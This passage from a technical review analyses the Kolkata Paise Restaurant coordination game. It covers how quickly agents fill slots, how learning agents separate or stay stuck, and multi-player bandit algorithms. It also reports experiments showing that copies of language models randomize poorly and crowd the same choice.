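Utilization passes 99% in the fifth round with visible vacancies, but takes nearly 100 rounds to do so with blind search. Agents in both columns remember whether they won and react the same way, so the whole difference comes from information about which slots were empty. The strict crowd-avoiding rule also uses that information, but its utilization never exceeds 46% because winners leave their slots too.

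The published convergence times mostly agree with these derivations. Chakrabarti and colleagues remark that with equal slots and visible vacancies, every agent finds a slot within N days. This limit holds even with the worst luck, because at least one empty slot gets a visitor in every round. The average time is far shorter, at about eight rounds for a thousand agents and only about seven more for a million. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, give a time of order $\log N$ for a related rule in which losers see the vacancies and winners move up one place in the ranking each round.

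Blind search takes a number of rounds proportional to N if every slot has to be filled. When one agent is looking for the only empty slot among 1,000, the search takes about 1,000 rounds on average. Adding up the expected waits for the last slot, the one before it and so on gives a total of $N\pi^2/6$, or about 1.6N rounds.

Biswas and colleagues simulated a slightly different rule. The winner at each slot always returns, and the losers from a crowd of $n$ return with probability $1/n$ and otherwise search blindly. All the slots were full after about $eN$ (2.7N) rounds in populations of up to 6,400. Late in the process, nearly all losers have met just one other agent, so they return half the time, which should double the 1.6N to about 3.3N. The gap between 2.7N and 3.3N may be due to chance, because the wait for the last slot varies enormously from run to run and they averaged only 30 runs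 for each population size. Their explanation for the factor $e$ is loose because it rests on the share of slots that have exactly one visitor under random choice, which is little help in predicting how long the last few losers have to search.

They also conclude from these times that agents who remember only one round probably can't do better than about 80% utilization in a time that doesn't grow with N. The derivation for blind search contradicts this. After ten rounds about 92% of the slots are full, whatever the population size, and the agents need to know only whether they were served. A large N means the last few slots take longer to fill, but it hardly affects how soon utilization reaches 90% or 99%. *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2025) still cites 80% as the average payoff that randomized strategies can achieve, but that figure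 describes one family of rules, and agents with a one-round memory can do better.

Even without a full list of vacancies, agents may do better with some information than by searching blindly. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2017), in *Emergence of distributed coordination in Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem with finite information*, report that limited knowledge of competitors raises utilization substantially when agents combine it with reinforcement learning.

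When slots are equal and vacancies are visible, self-interested agents also have good reason to follow win-stay, lose-shift. If the others follow the rule, a winner is sure to keep its slot. A loser has at least a 63% chance of being served if it tries a vacant slot, compared with at most 50% if it tries a returning winner's slot. No agent can do better by switching to another rule. Chance determines which of the N! efficient equilibria the agents reach.

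With blind search, an agent is less sure of keeping its slot, because a searching agent may arrive and win the draw for it. The slot stays in use either way, and missed rounds are spread fairly evenly among the agents. In the large populations that Biswas and colleagues simulated, even the unluckiest agents had been served in about nine rounds out of ten by the time all the slots were full.

### How a common ranking can undo an efficient outcome

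If some slots are better than others, the agents may not keep their slots once each has its own. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect this efficient outcome to break down, but whether it does depends on how much the agents care about later rounds and how they expect the others to react.

If the best slot is worth 1 and an agent holds a slot worth 0.8, challenging the holder of the best slot lowers the agent's expected payoff in that round from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent that maximizes only its payoff in the current round therefore keeps its slot.

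Trying for the best slot can be worthwhile if the agent considers later rounds and the others follow win-stay, lose-shift and can see which slots are vacant. If the challenger wins, it returns to the best slot in every later round, and the previous holder sees that the challenger's old slot is empty and moves there. If the challenger loses, its old slot is still free and it can go back. The challenger therefore gets 0.3 less on average in the first round, but has a 50% chance of gaining 0.2 in each round after that. On average, it makes up the initial loss after three more rounds.

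For a slot worth $v$, the number of later rounds needed to break even is

$$\frac{2v-1}{1-v}.$$

An agent whose slot is worth 0.6 recovers the loss from a challenge within one round, while one whose slot is worth 0.9 needs eight. The agents with the worst slots are therefore the first to have an incentive to challenge. In a game with no fixed end, nearly all agents will eventually have that incentive unless they discount the future heavily. If an agent values each round at $\delta$ times the one before, a challenge from a slot worth 0.8 is worthwhile when $\delta$ is above 0.75.

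But this assumes that the displaced agent gives way. If it keeps coming back to the best slot instead, the challenger gets only 0.5 per round for as long as the dispute lasts, less than the 0.8 it gave up. So patience does not destabilize an efficient outcome if the agents expect holders to defend their slots. Even a completely impatient agent, however, will move if it believes the holder of a better slot is about to leave. If several agents challenge at once, each one's chance of winning drops from a half to a third, a quarter and so on, which makes challenging less attractive.

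Dhar and colleagues describe a similar temptation in the minority game. Once the agents are split as evenly as possible, an agent on the losing side can't gain in the next round by switching alone, because its move would put the other side in the majority. It may still want to switch to upset the split and improve its chances in the round after. It has nothing to lose because it currently gets nothing, whereas an agent with a poor KPR slot has to risk a meal. Dhar and colleagues suggest that agents might agree to keep such a split for a set number of rounds, since over a long period everyone would spend about the same time on the winning side.

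Under the rule that sends all winners to the best slot, about 433 of 1,000 agents arrive there together, so each has about a 1 in 433 chance of being served. An agent that returned to its previous slot instead would have about a 76% chance. Even a patient agent would soon abandon this rule if it understood what the others were doing. The 43% figure therefore describes agents that follow the ranking and ignore the crowd.

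A single challenge leaves only the challenger's old slot empty, and only for one round, because the loser of the draw then takes it. Even ten challenges per round among 1,000 agents would leave only about 1% of the slots empty if the losers could see the vacancies. Taking turns at the best slot would remove much of the motive for such challenges, but it requires agents to give up a good slot voluntarily.

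## Whether learning agents settle into separate slots

Agents that learn from their own results can end up in separate slots without anyone assigning them. Even if they start out alike, chance gives them different results, so they learn to behave differently and the first premise behind the 37% loss no longer holds. Two learners separate from almost any starting point. Larger groups usually do too, though it can take a very long time. If all the agents jointly train a single policy (the rule that turns what an agent observes into a choice), they may never separate.

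### Two learners and two slots

Take two agents and two slots worth 1 each. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 chooses slot 1, and $y$ the probability that agent 2 does. Agent 1 expects $1-y/2$ at slot 1 and $1/2+y/2$ at slot 2, so slot 1 is better for it by $1/2-y$. In a standard model of learning, the replicator equation, the probability of a choice rises in proportion to how much more it pays than the agent's average. For the two agents this gives

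$$x' = x(1-x)\left(\tfrac12-y\right), \qquad y' = y(1-y)\left(\tfrac12-x\right),$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are rates of change. Each agent moves away from the slot that the other one favours. Both stand still at $x=y=1/2$, the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where they fill 75% of the slots on average.

But this equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts the agents from some directions and repels them in others. Close to it, the average of $x$ and $y$ moves back towards 1/2 at a rate of 1/4, while the difference $x-y$ grows at the same rate. The agents also move apart when they are farther from the equilibrium. The log-odds $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ change at the rates $1/2-y$ and $1/2-x$, so the gap between the log-odds changes at the rate $x-y$. If agent 1 is even slightly more likely than agent 2 to choose slot 1, the gap keeps widening until agent 1 always takes slot 1 and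 agent 2 always takes slot 2.

If the agents start at 0.51 and 0.49, they reach 0.9 and 0.1 after about 17 time units in the equations, and by then they fill 91% of the slots. If they start ten times closer together, at 0.501 and 0.499, they take 26 units to reach the same point. A smaller starting difference therefore delays the separation but doesn't prevent it.

Unequal slot values change little as long as the worse slot is worth more than half as much as the better one. With slots worth 1 and 0.8, the gap in log-odds changes at the rate $0.9(x-y)$, and the agent that is more likely to choose the better slot ends up with it. If the worse slot is worth only 0.4, both agents learn to choose the better one, and half the capacity goes unused.

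### How luck makes identical agents different

The equations describe average changes, so two agents that start at the same point would never separate. Real learners receive random rewards, which can separate them. In the simplest reinforcement model, an agent keeps a score for each slot, adds whatever it earns there, and chooses slots in proportion to their scores. Suppose both agents start with a score of 1 for each of two slots, both go to slot 1, and agent 1 wins the draw. Its score for slot 1 rises to 2, so it will return with probability 2/3. Agent 2 earned nothing and still chooses each slot with probability 1/2, but its expected reward is now 5/6 at slot 2 and only 2/3 at slot 1.

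Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved that such differences decide the outcome in a closely related game. Each of N players either enters a market, where the payoff falls as more players enter, or stays out for a fixed payoff. For any number of players, every mixed equilibrium is a saddle point. Except for special values of the market's capacity, players who learn by reinforcement settle with probability one into a pure equilibrium, in which some always enter and the rest never do. With two players and suitable payoffs, the game has the same replicator equations as those above.

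The proof concerns the long run, and this kind of reinforcement learning is slow. Scores grow as rewards accumulate, so each new reward shifts the probabilities less. Near the mixed equilibrium, the two agents earn 0.75 per round on average, and a small difference between them grows only with the cube root of the number of rounds. The difference therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds to become ten times as large. Luck matters most in the first few rounds, when a single reward can still change an agent's probabilities a lot.

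### Separate learners and a shared policy

Now suppose that developers train one policy and both agents use it. Then $x=y$ at all times, and the two equations collapse into

$$x' = x(1-x)\left(\tfrac12-x\right).$$

Under a shared policy, differences between the agents cannot grow, and the policy converges to 1/2. Starting from 0.9, it comes within one percentage point of 1/2 after 17 time units, the same time the separate learners took to move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.9 and 0.1. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but separate learners approach full utilization, while the shared policy reaches only 75%.

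A lucky win does not help agents with a shared policy settle into separate slots either, because any reward changes both agents alike. In the example where agent 1 wins the draw at slot 1, a pooled score would raise both agents' probability of choosing slot 1 to 2/3. The chance of a collision in the next round would then rise from 1/2 to 5/9.

Pooling is common in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Emmons and colleagues note that each agent may collect its own observations and rewards but update one shared set of parameters, and that searching only for shared rules makes the search much smaller. To test how often agents could do better by diverging from a shared rule, they generated random team games with two to five players and two to five actions. In 36% to 60% of games, depending on their size, the best shared rule they found involved randomizing. In all of those games, small coordinated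 differences between the agents would have raised the team's payoff.

Agents that share a policy can still choose different slots if the policy receives different inputs for each of them, as win-stay, lose-shift does. So the policy that gets stuck ignores both the agent's identity and its history. Developers could give the policy that information, or copy the trained policy and let each copy keep learning from its own rewards. The copies would start at the saddle point, and random differences would push them off it.

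### When separate learners stay identical

Agents that learn separately can still fail to settle into different slots if they start alike and learn from the same information. Källström's *Multi-Agent Learning* gives an example with two agents who each earn 1 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Both use fictitious play, meaning each counts the other's past choices and picks the best reply to those frequencies. Both start out believing the other is slightly more likely to choose A, so both choose B. Each then expects B and switches to A, and they keep switching together forever. Each agent chooses A half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, so an operator who looked only at average frequencies would see a balanced load even though the agents collide in every round.

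Randomizing agents can also synchronize if they react too strongly. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras) studies agents who keep a weight for each slot and cut it more sharply the more crowded they expect the slot to be. Its simplest game, with two agents and two equal slots, has the same incentives as the one above. In one example, the agents start with the same probabilities as each other and cut a slot's weight about 150 times more if they have to share it than if they have it to themselves. From nearly every such start, they end up in a two-round cycle. Solving for the cycle shows that both choose slot 1 with 86% probability in one round and 14% in the next. On average they fill 62% of the slots, compared with 75% if they tossed coins.

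A slightly different formula for the weights removes the cycles. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that agents using it converge to a Nash equilibrium even with large steps, and even if only some of them update in a given round. But the equilibrium may be inefficient. If the two agents start with identical probabilities, their probabilities stay identical and they converge to the wasteful coin toss.

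Much the same happens in the minority game. Chakraborti and colleagues describe learners who all start with the same scores and see the same results. Above a critical learning rate, they overreact together to random fluctuations, and the imbalance between the two sides grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square root. Agents with more varied starting scores split more evenly between the two sides and can learn faster before this herding begins.

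Another remedy is for each agent to account for its own effect on the crowd. An agent that ignores this effect will always find its current side somewhat too busy, because it is there itself. Even a small correction leads agents to split almost evenly between the two sides. Ignoring the effect would also hurt agents in KPR, where an agent alone at its slot would count one visitor there and none at an empty slot, and might leave although it had nothing to gain.

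### Larger groups

The symmetric mixed equilibrium remains a saddle point with N agents and N equal slots. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which agent $i$'s probability of choosing a particular slot exceeds $1/N$, and let $r$ be the share of slots that would get two or more visitors under random choice. This share is 25% for two agents and about 26% for a large population. For small deviations, the replicator equation becomes

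$$\delta_i' = -\frac{r}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_j.$$

Adding this up over all agents shows that any excess demand for a slot shrinks at the rate $r$. Subtracting one agent's equation from another's shows that the difference between them grows at the rate $r/(N-1)$. With two agents the rates are equal, and a small difference doubles in 2.8 time units, compared with about 260 for 100 agents. Total demand for each slot therefore evens out long before the individual agents settle, and for a long time the group looks as if it had converged to random choice.

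*Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) shows that learning with multiplicative weights leads to pure equilibria in almost all atomic congestion games. In these games, as in KPR, each agent is a whole unit of demand and the payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Palaiopanos and colleagues add that the result holds with high probability for randomized versions of the algorithm if the steps are small enough. Under the half-value condition, every pure equilibrium of KPR uses all the slots, so this is good evidence that separate learners can eliminate the loss. Slots of exactly equal value could be an exception to the "almost all" result, although the calculation above shows that random choice is unstable there too.

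Game theorists also study this kind of problem as dispersion games, in which any number of agents want to spread out as much as possible over the available choices. In *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, Alpern and Reyniers show that agents can gradually spread out even if they are indistinguishable and cannot communicate.

### Algorithms designed to separate agents

A designer can give agents an algorithm built to separate them, rather than rely on a general learning method to do so. Researchers have worked on this for radios that share channels without a central controller. They treat it as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees only the result of its own choice. Collisions usually follow the harsher rule of Polenakis and colleagues, under which a channel that two radios choose serves neither.

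Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, introduced an algorithm called Musical Chairs for this setting. It assumes fewer agents than slots, and agents who can tell a collision from a bad result. The agents don't need to know how many others there are. They go through three steps:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, each agent chooses slots at random. It estimates each slot's quality from the rounds in which it had no collision, and the number of agents from the share of rounds in which it did.
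2. If it estimates that there are N agents, it chooses at random among what it believes are the N best slots until it has one to itself.
3. It then stays at that slot for good.

The counting works because an agent choosing among $K$ slots avoids a collision with probability $(1-1/K)^{N-1}$. With ten slots and six agents, this probability is 59%, and an agent that observes it can solve for $N$. Once the agents have the right count and ranking, each one settles within about $7.4N$ rounds on average. The total loss then stops growing.

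The learning phase takes much longer than the settling phase. In a simulation with six agents and ten slots, Rosenski and colleagues used 3,000 learning rounds, while an agent needs at most 44 rounds on average to settle. Their proof requires a far longer learning phase. If the sixth and seventh best slots differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 575,000 rounds for a 95% chance of success. In the standard KPR game, agents already know how the slots rank and how many agents there are, so they could skip this phase.

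Agents find it harder to settle if they cannot tell whether a missing reward came from a collision or bad luck. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) analyses agents who claim a slot only after getting a reward from it. Suppose ten agents share ten slots and one slot is still free. By the paper's formula, a searching agent has at least a 3.9% chance per round of claiming that slot if it always gives a reward, but only 0.39% if it gives one a tenth of the time. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) avoids the delay from slots that rarely give rewards. Each agent first finds one reliable slot. The agents then compete for positions in time instead of for different slots, and the position an agent wins becomes its personal number.

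With such numbers the agents can also take turns. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes a rotation in which each agent is always one place further down the ranking than the agent numbered just before it, with the last place followed by the first. This produces the cyclically fair outcome that Banerjee and colleagues proposed for KPR.

All these guarantees assume that every agent follows the algorithm. Rosenski and colleagues leave open what would happen if some agents were greedy.

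### Why low regret does not imply efficiency

Many learning algorithms have a no-regret guarantee, which means that an agent's average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the other agents do. Regret is the payoff the agent could have had by always choosing the best single slot, given what the others did, minus the payoff it actually got.

This protects an agent from doing worse than a fixed choice, but it doesn't make the group efficient. When agents in a large population choose at random, 37% of the slots stay empty, but no agent has any regret, because staying at any single slot would have given it the same average payoff.

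No-regret agents can do slightly worse than that. Imagine that in every round 37.5% of slots are empty, 25% have one visitor and 37.5% have two, with the agents randomly rearranged each time. The average agent gets 0.625. An agent that always went to the same slot would find it empty, with one other visitor or with two others in the same proportions, and would expect

$$0.375\times 1+0.25\times\tfrac12+0.375\times\tfrac13=0.625.$$

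So there is no regret here either, and utilization is 62.5%.

With equal slots and a large population, agents without regret fill at least 5/8 of the slots in the long run. An agent who joins $n\geq1$ others at a slot receives $1/(n+1)$, which is at least $2/3-n/6$, and an agent alone at a slot receives 1. If agents fill a share $f$ of the slots, a randomly chosen fixed slot therefore yields at least $5/6-f/3$ on average. Agents without regret do at least as well as this, and their average payoff is $f$, so $f\geq5/6-f/3$, which gives $f\geq5/8$.

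Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, prove that learning algorithms can produce such patterns. For any pattern of play in which no agent would gain on average by committing to a fixed choice, there are no-regret algorithms whose average play approaches it. Agents with a no-regret guarantee can therefore reach any utilization from 62.5% to 100%, depending on the algorithm.

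The guarantee is weaker still for the longest queue. Palaiopanos and colleagues cite results for a game in which $n$ agents choose among $n$ equal servers and want to avoid crowds. The busiest server's load is on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ in the worst Nash equilibrium, but it can reach the order of $\sqrt n$ with no-regret algorithms.

No-regret learning can also be efficient. Monnot and Piliouras construct an algorithm that keeps an agent's regret low against any opponents and, when every agent uses it, brings play as close as desired to a chosen equilibrium. The agents try every combination of choices, signal their payoffs to one another through their moves, compute the equilibrium and then watch for deviations. However, the learning phase is exponentially long, and signaling through moves breaks the assumption that agents cannot communicate.

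### Sorting in experiments with people

Duffy and Hopkins tested whether groups of human players sort themselves into regular entrants and regular non-entrants. In each of nine sessions, six students played the same market-entry game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid \$8. A single entrant earned \$10.20, two earned \$8.20 each, three earned \$6.20 each, and each further entrant lowered the payoff by another \$2. In the pure equilibria, two players always enter and four never do. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with a probability of 22%.

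The sessions differed in what players learned after each round. The table shows how unequally players entered in the last ten rounds, using the average Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if all six players enter equally often and 0.67 if only the same two enter.

| What players saw | Inequality of entry | Sessions that ended in a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 0.62 | 0 of 3 |
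| Also the payoff rule and the number of entrants | 0.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Also who had entered | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |

With full information, one group settled for good in round 54 and another in round 85. The third held a pure equilibrium for only seven rounds. Players who saw only their own payoffs did not know they were in a game with others, but they came close to sorting by the end. This fits the prediction that reinforcement learners will sort, but slowly.

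The learning models predict that knowing who had entered should make no difference, because payoffs depend only on how many enter. But it clearly helped, whereas knowing only the number of entrants did not. One possible reason is that players could establish themselves as regular entrants. In the group that settled first, three players competed for the two places at some cost to themselves until one gave up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of this, and three sessions per condition are too few to settle the question.

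The students also had little incentive to separate. A group earned less than 1% more in a pure equilibrium than in the symmetric mixed one, whereas in the KPR game with two equal slots it would earn a third more. Software agents may therefore have a stronger reason to separate than these students did.

### Turnover, delay and exploration

Most convergence results for learning agents assume a fixed group. When agents come and go, those that remain may have misjudged the slots. Rosenski and colleagues describe how this can happen with an earlier algorithm by Avner and Mannor, in which agents explore less and less over time. In their example, one agent occupies the better of two slots. A second agent arrives late and collides whenever it tries that slot, so it never learns how good the slot is. By the time the first agent leaves, the second has almost stopped exploring and can stay at the worse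 slot for a very long time.

Their own solution is to restart Musical Chairs at regular intervals, using a clock that all agents share. This works if arrivals and departures are rare enough, but the agents must repeat the learning phase after each restart. In simulations with ten slots and about five agents, restarting did better than the earlier algorithm in a run of six million rounds when an agent arrived or left about every 490,000 rounds, but not in a run of 500,000 rounds with a change about every 61,000. Fleets whose members change every few hundred rounds are far outside this range.

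Simpler agents also lose efficiency through turnover. Suppose slots are equal, every agent keeps a slot once it has one, and newcomers replace 1% of the agents each round. About 9% of the slots are empty at any time if agents without a slot search blindly, compared with 0.6% if they can see which slots are vacant.

Delayed feedback makes overreaction more likely, because agents keep leaving a slot after the crowd has gone. In the two-agent game of Palaiopanos and colleagues, identical agents who see results immediately start to swing back and forth when they cut a slot's weight more than about 55 times as sharply for sharing it as for being alone. That threshold falls to 7.4 when results arrive one round late. When they arrive ten rounds late, it is 1.35, so even cautious learners can fall into cycles.

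Exploration wastes slots too, since an agent that tries another slot leaves its own empty. If all agents have settled but each tries a random slot in 5% of rounds, nearly 5% of the slots are empty on average. Agents can avoid this by exploring less as they gain experience, but then they are slow to find better slots that become free.

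## Why copies of one model choose the same slot

Learning agents can settle on different slots because luck gives them different experiences. Copies of one language model that each choose once from the same prompt have no such differences, so they can spread out only by choosing at random. Language models are bad at this, and copies tend to favour the same answer even when they have a reason to differ. They can leave far more slots empty than the 37% expected from uniformly random choice.

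### From random choice to identical choice

Suppose ten agents choose among ten equal slots. They may choose uniformly at random, share a lopsided rule that picks one slot with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/18, or all pick the same slot with certainty. The agreement rate in the table is the probability that two independently queried agents pick the same slot.

| How the agents choose | Agreement rate | Utilization, ten agents | Utilization, large population |
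|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 10% | 65% | 63% |
| Half the probability on one slot | 28% | 49% | 39% |
| All at the same slot | 100% | 10% | Near 0% |

Under the lopsided rule, the favourite slot almost always has a visitor, but each of the others has one only 44% of the time. Copies that choose independently can do no better than the mixed equilibrium, and they can do much worse.

An agent at the favourite slot gets served 20% of the time, compared with 78% at any other slot. But if the copies all notice this and reason the same way, they may all move to the same second choice.

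A fairly low agreement rate does not guarantee good use of capacity. If each of the ten agents chooses at random among the same four slots, two of them agree just 25% of the time, yet the group fills only 38% of all the slots on average. Choices averaged over many rounds can also look well spread when the agents collide in every round. This happens in the fictitious-play example, and it can happen when all copies pick the first slot on a list whose order changes every round.

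### Copies with a reason to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured agreement among 16 language models and 301 people in the United States on 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a month or a positive number. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a bonus by matching a randomly chosen partner's answer, and a third by giving a different answer from their partner's. The models got similar instructions, which described the partner as another language model and did not specify the reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition, in separate sessions.

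| Condition | People | Copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the instructions: copies agreed less than half as often when they had to differ as when they could give any answer. But they still agreed nearly seven times as often as people did. Their 27% agreement rate is close to that of the lopsided rule above, under which ten agents fill about half of ten slots. The comparison is rough because most of the questions had far more than ten possible answers.

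The models varied widely around the average. When they had to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, while copies of GPT-4o agreed 39% of the time. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the instructions, with agreement rates of 92%, 92% and 93% in the three conditions. The ten models that reason at length before answering agreed less often in the last condition, averaging 17%, compared with 44% for the other six, or 34% without Gemma. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest ones.

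The models' written reasoning shows that they mostly understood the task. When they had to differ, they wrote about avoiding obvious answers and choosing obscure ones, but copies often consider the same answers obscure. When asked to name any month, the models most often said January, in 23% of answers. When they had to differ, they said September in 30% of answers, so the supposedly less obvious month was more popular than the obvious one had been. People's most common answer under the same instruction was February, at 17%.

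The models knew of other answers they could give. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of them to list 100 valid answers, or every answer for months and letters, and most of the lists were nearly complete. Each model then had to pick one entry from its own list at random. Copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models under the ordinary instruction to differ, but perfectly random picks from identical lists would have agreed only about 2% of the time. When one copy picked from a list and the other followed the ordinary instruction, agreement fell to 4%, the same as between people. Part of that drop came from the two copies following different procedures.

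Other ways of adding variety helped less. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model produces less likely words. Copies agreed less often at the highest temperature each model allowed and more often at the lowest, but people were better at differing at both settings. Higher temperatures also made it harder for the models to match when they needed to. Giving each copy a persona with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of the human participants narrowed the gap between models and people but did not close it.

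People also had the advantage that each participant was a different person, while asking one model 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times. The 8% for all pairs of models is therefore a fairer comparison with the human 4%, and suggests that much of the gap comes from using copies.

### Copies that know they are copies

An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself could conclude that the copy will make the same obvious choice. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, telling models that their partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points, although the models wrote more about randomizing.

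The results in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* look much better at first. In its experiments, 13 models were told in their instructions that the other player was running the same model, and they played several types of two-player game with two to ten actions each. A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst possible outcome.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games. With two actions, a score of −0.5 means the copies chose different actions a quarter of the time, half as often as if they had tossed coins. One of these models, Gemma 3 12B, did well in games that reward matching.

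But truly identical copies could not have scored as high as GPT-5.6 Luna did. If each independently chooses the first of two actions with probability $p$, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two agents who draw independently from the same distribution over $K$ options choose the same option with probability at least $1/K$. This holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature.

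With two actions, identical copies therefore can't average more than 0. With more actions they can score above 0, because the scale measures gains and losses in different units. But if every mismatch gives the same payoff, their average score with $k$ actions can't exceed $1-2/k$, a limit that averages about 0.57 over the game sizes tested. The two players' prompts must have differed in some way.

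The most likely difference between the players is a pair of labels. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* describes querying the two instances "as Players 1 and 2", but it also attributes the weaker models' failures to the lack of a player index, and it does not print the prompts. Even without labels, the payoff table could have distinguished the players if one chose its rows and the other its columns. So the high scores are good evidence that a strong model can use a small difference between the players, but they don't show that copies can choose differently without one.

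Weaker models may not use a label they are given. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B choose among eight balls at the same time. A copy got a ball only if the other didn't choose it, and the pair had ten steps to collect all eight. At temperature zero, they never finished. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because neither name indicates which ball to take.

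At a temperature of 0.7, labelled copies that chose the most useful action finished in 41% of trials across this and two similar tasks. Copies that first predicted each other's choices finished in 73%, though only about 30% of their predictions were right. A wrong prediction can still help if it leads the copies to choose different balls.

Larger groups also did worse in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. Its team games involve two teams of two or three agents, and in one of these games the payoff falls as more agents use the same resource, as in KPR. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 in this game, but eight of the 11 open-weight models did worse than in equilibrium. With three actions, nearly all scores in the team games fell below zero, except in games where each team had to reach a target number.

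Cost kept the two strongest models out of the team games, so it is unclear whether ten copies of either could spread themselves over ten slots. Telling one player from another would not be enough, because each copy would need its own label and all ten would have to match labels to slots in the same way.

The models in this study also never had to choose at random, which language models do poorly. They stated a probability for each action, and the researchers calculated the average payoff.

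### How well language models randomize

A language model draws each word or word fragment from a set of probabilities, so it could in principle choose at random, but training often puts nearly all the probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. If ten agents chose among ten numbered slots this way, and spread their few other answers evenly, they would fill only about 13% of the slots on average.

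Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to pick 42, and it then chose 37 in 52% of calls. As with the months, ruling out the favourite answer created a new favourite. Models from five other families had favourite numbers of their own.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities in a requested distribution, or to write out a whole list of example draws, the result was close to the target. It failed when it had to make one draw per call, as each agent in a fleet does when it makes its own choice. A model could therefore describe the mixed equilibrium perfectly and still pick the same slot as all its copies.

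Raising the temperature may not be enough to fix this. For some targets, GPT-4o favored one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In all three model families they compared, the tuned version was further from the target probabilities than the untuned version, though the untuned versions were also unreliable.

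Newer models still have this weakness. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 tasks that involve drawing from a probability distribution, querying each model 100 times per task. A model passed a task if a lenient statistical test could not tell its answers from genuine random draws. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. Many of these tasks are harder than picking a slot, because the model must first work out the distribution from a story or code.

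In a more direct test, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) asked six recent models to choose between two letters with given probabilities, in a new conversation each time. The prompt stated one letter's probability and left the remaining probability to the other letter. When both were supposed to be equally likely, GPT-6 Luna chose the letter whose probability was stated 84% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 63% of the time. Two copies of Luna with the same prompt would therefore agree at least 73% of the time. If the letters were two equal slots, the copies would fill at most 63% of the capacity on average, compared with 75% for fair coin tosses.

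Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35% when the named letter came first in the prompt and 67% when it came second, which average to a seemingly better 51%. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemini and Haiku always picked the likelier letter. Letting the open-weight models reason before answering made their choices more predictable.

Foster found an even stronger effect of position in a game called matching pennies, where the first player wants to match the second's choice and the second wants to avoid a match. When the prizes gave the first player no reason to prefer either option, Luna, Haiku and Gemini took whichever was listed first in 97% to 99% of replies. Foster varied the order, so each option still got about half the choices overall. If a fleet with this habit shared one list of ten slots, it would fill barely more than one of them. If software shuffled the list separately for each agent,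 the same habit would produce nearly uniform random choices and fill about 65% of the slots.

### What a random-number tool can fix

Software can also supply the randomness directly. Foster let the models call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with given probabilities, they used it for almost every decision, and their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

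In matching pennies, where the models had to decide whether to randomize, some of them often did not use the tool. Gemma 4 31B used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one option offered the first player a much larger prize. Gemini used it every time with balanced prizes and 38% of the time with the most unequal ones. Without the tool, every model that reasoned before answering chose the option with the larger prize in at least 95% of the most unequal games, although in equilibrium the first player picks each option half the time.

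Many of the models' explanations contained a correct derivation of the equilibrium, followed by an argument for a single option anyway. One reply from Gemma 4 introduced its choice with "But since I have to pick one". People did much the same in an earlier laboratory experiment with this game, where 96% chose the larger prize.

If models behave similarly in KPR, a random-number tool will help most when slots are equally good. When one slot is clearly better, the agents may crowd into it without using the tool. An operator can avoid this by telling the agents which probabilities to use, or by having ordinary software make the draw.

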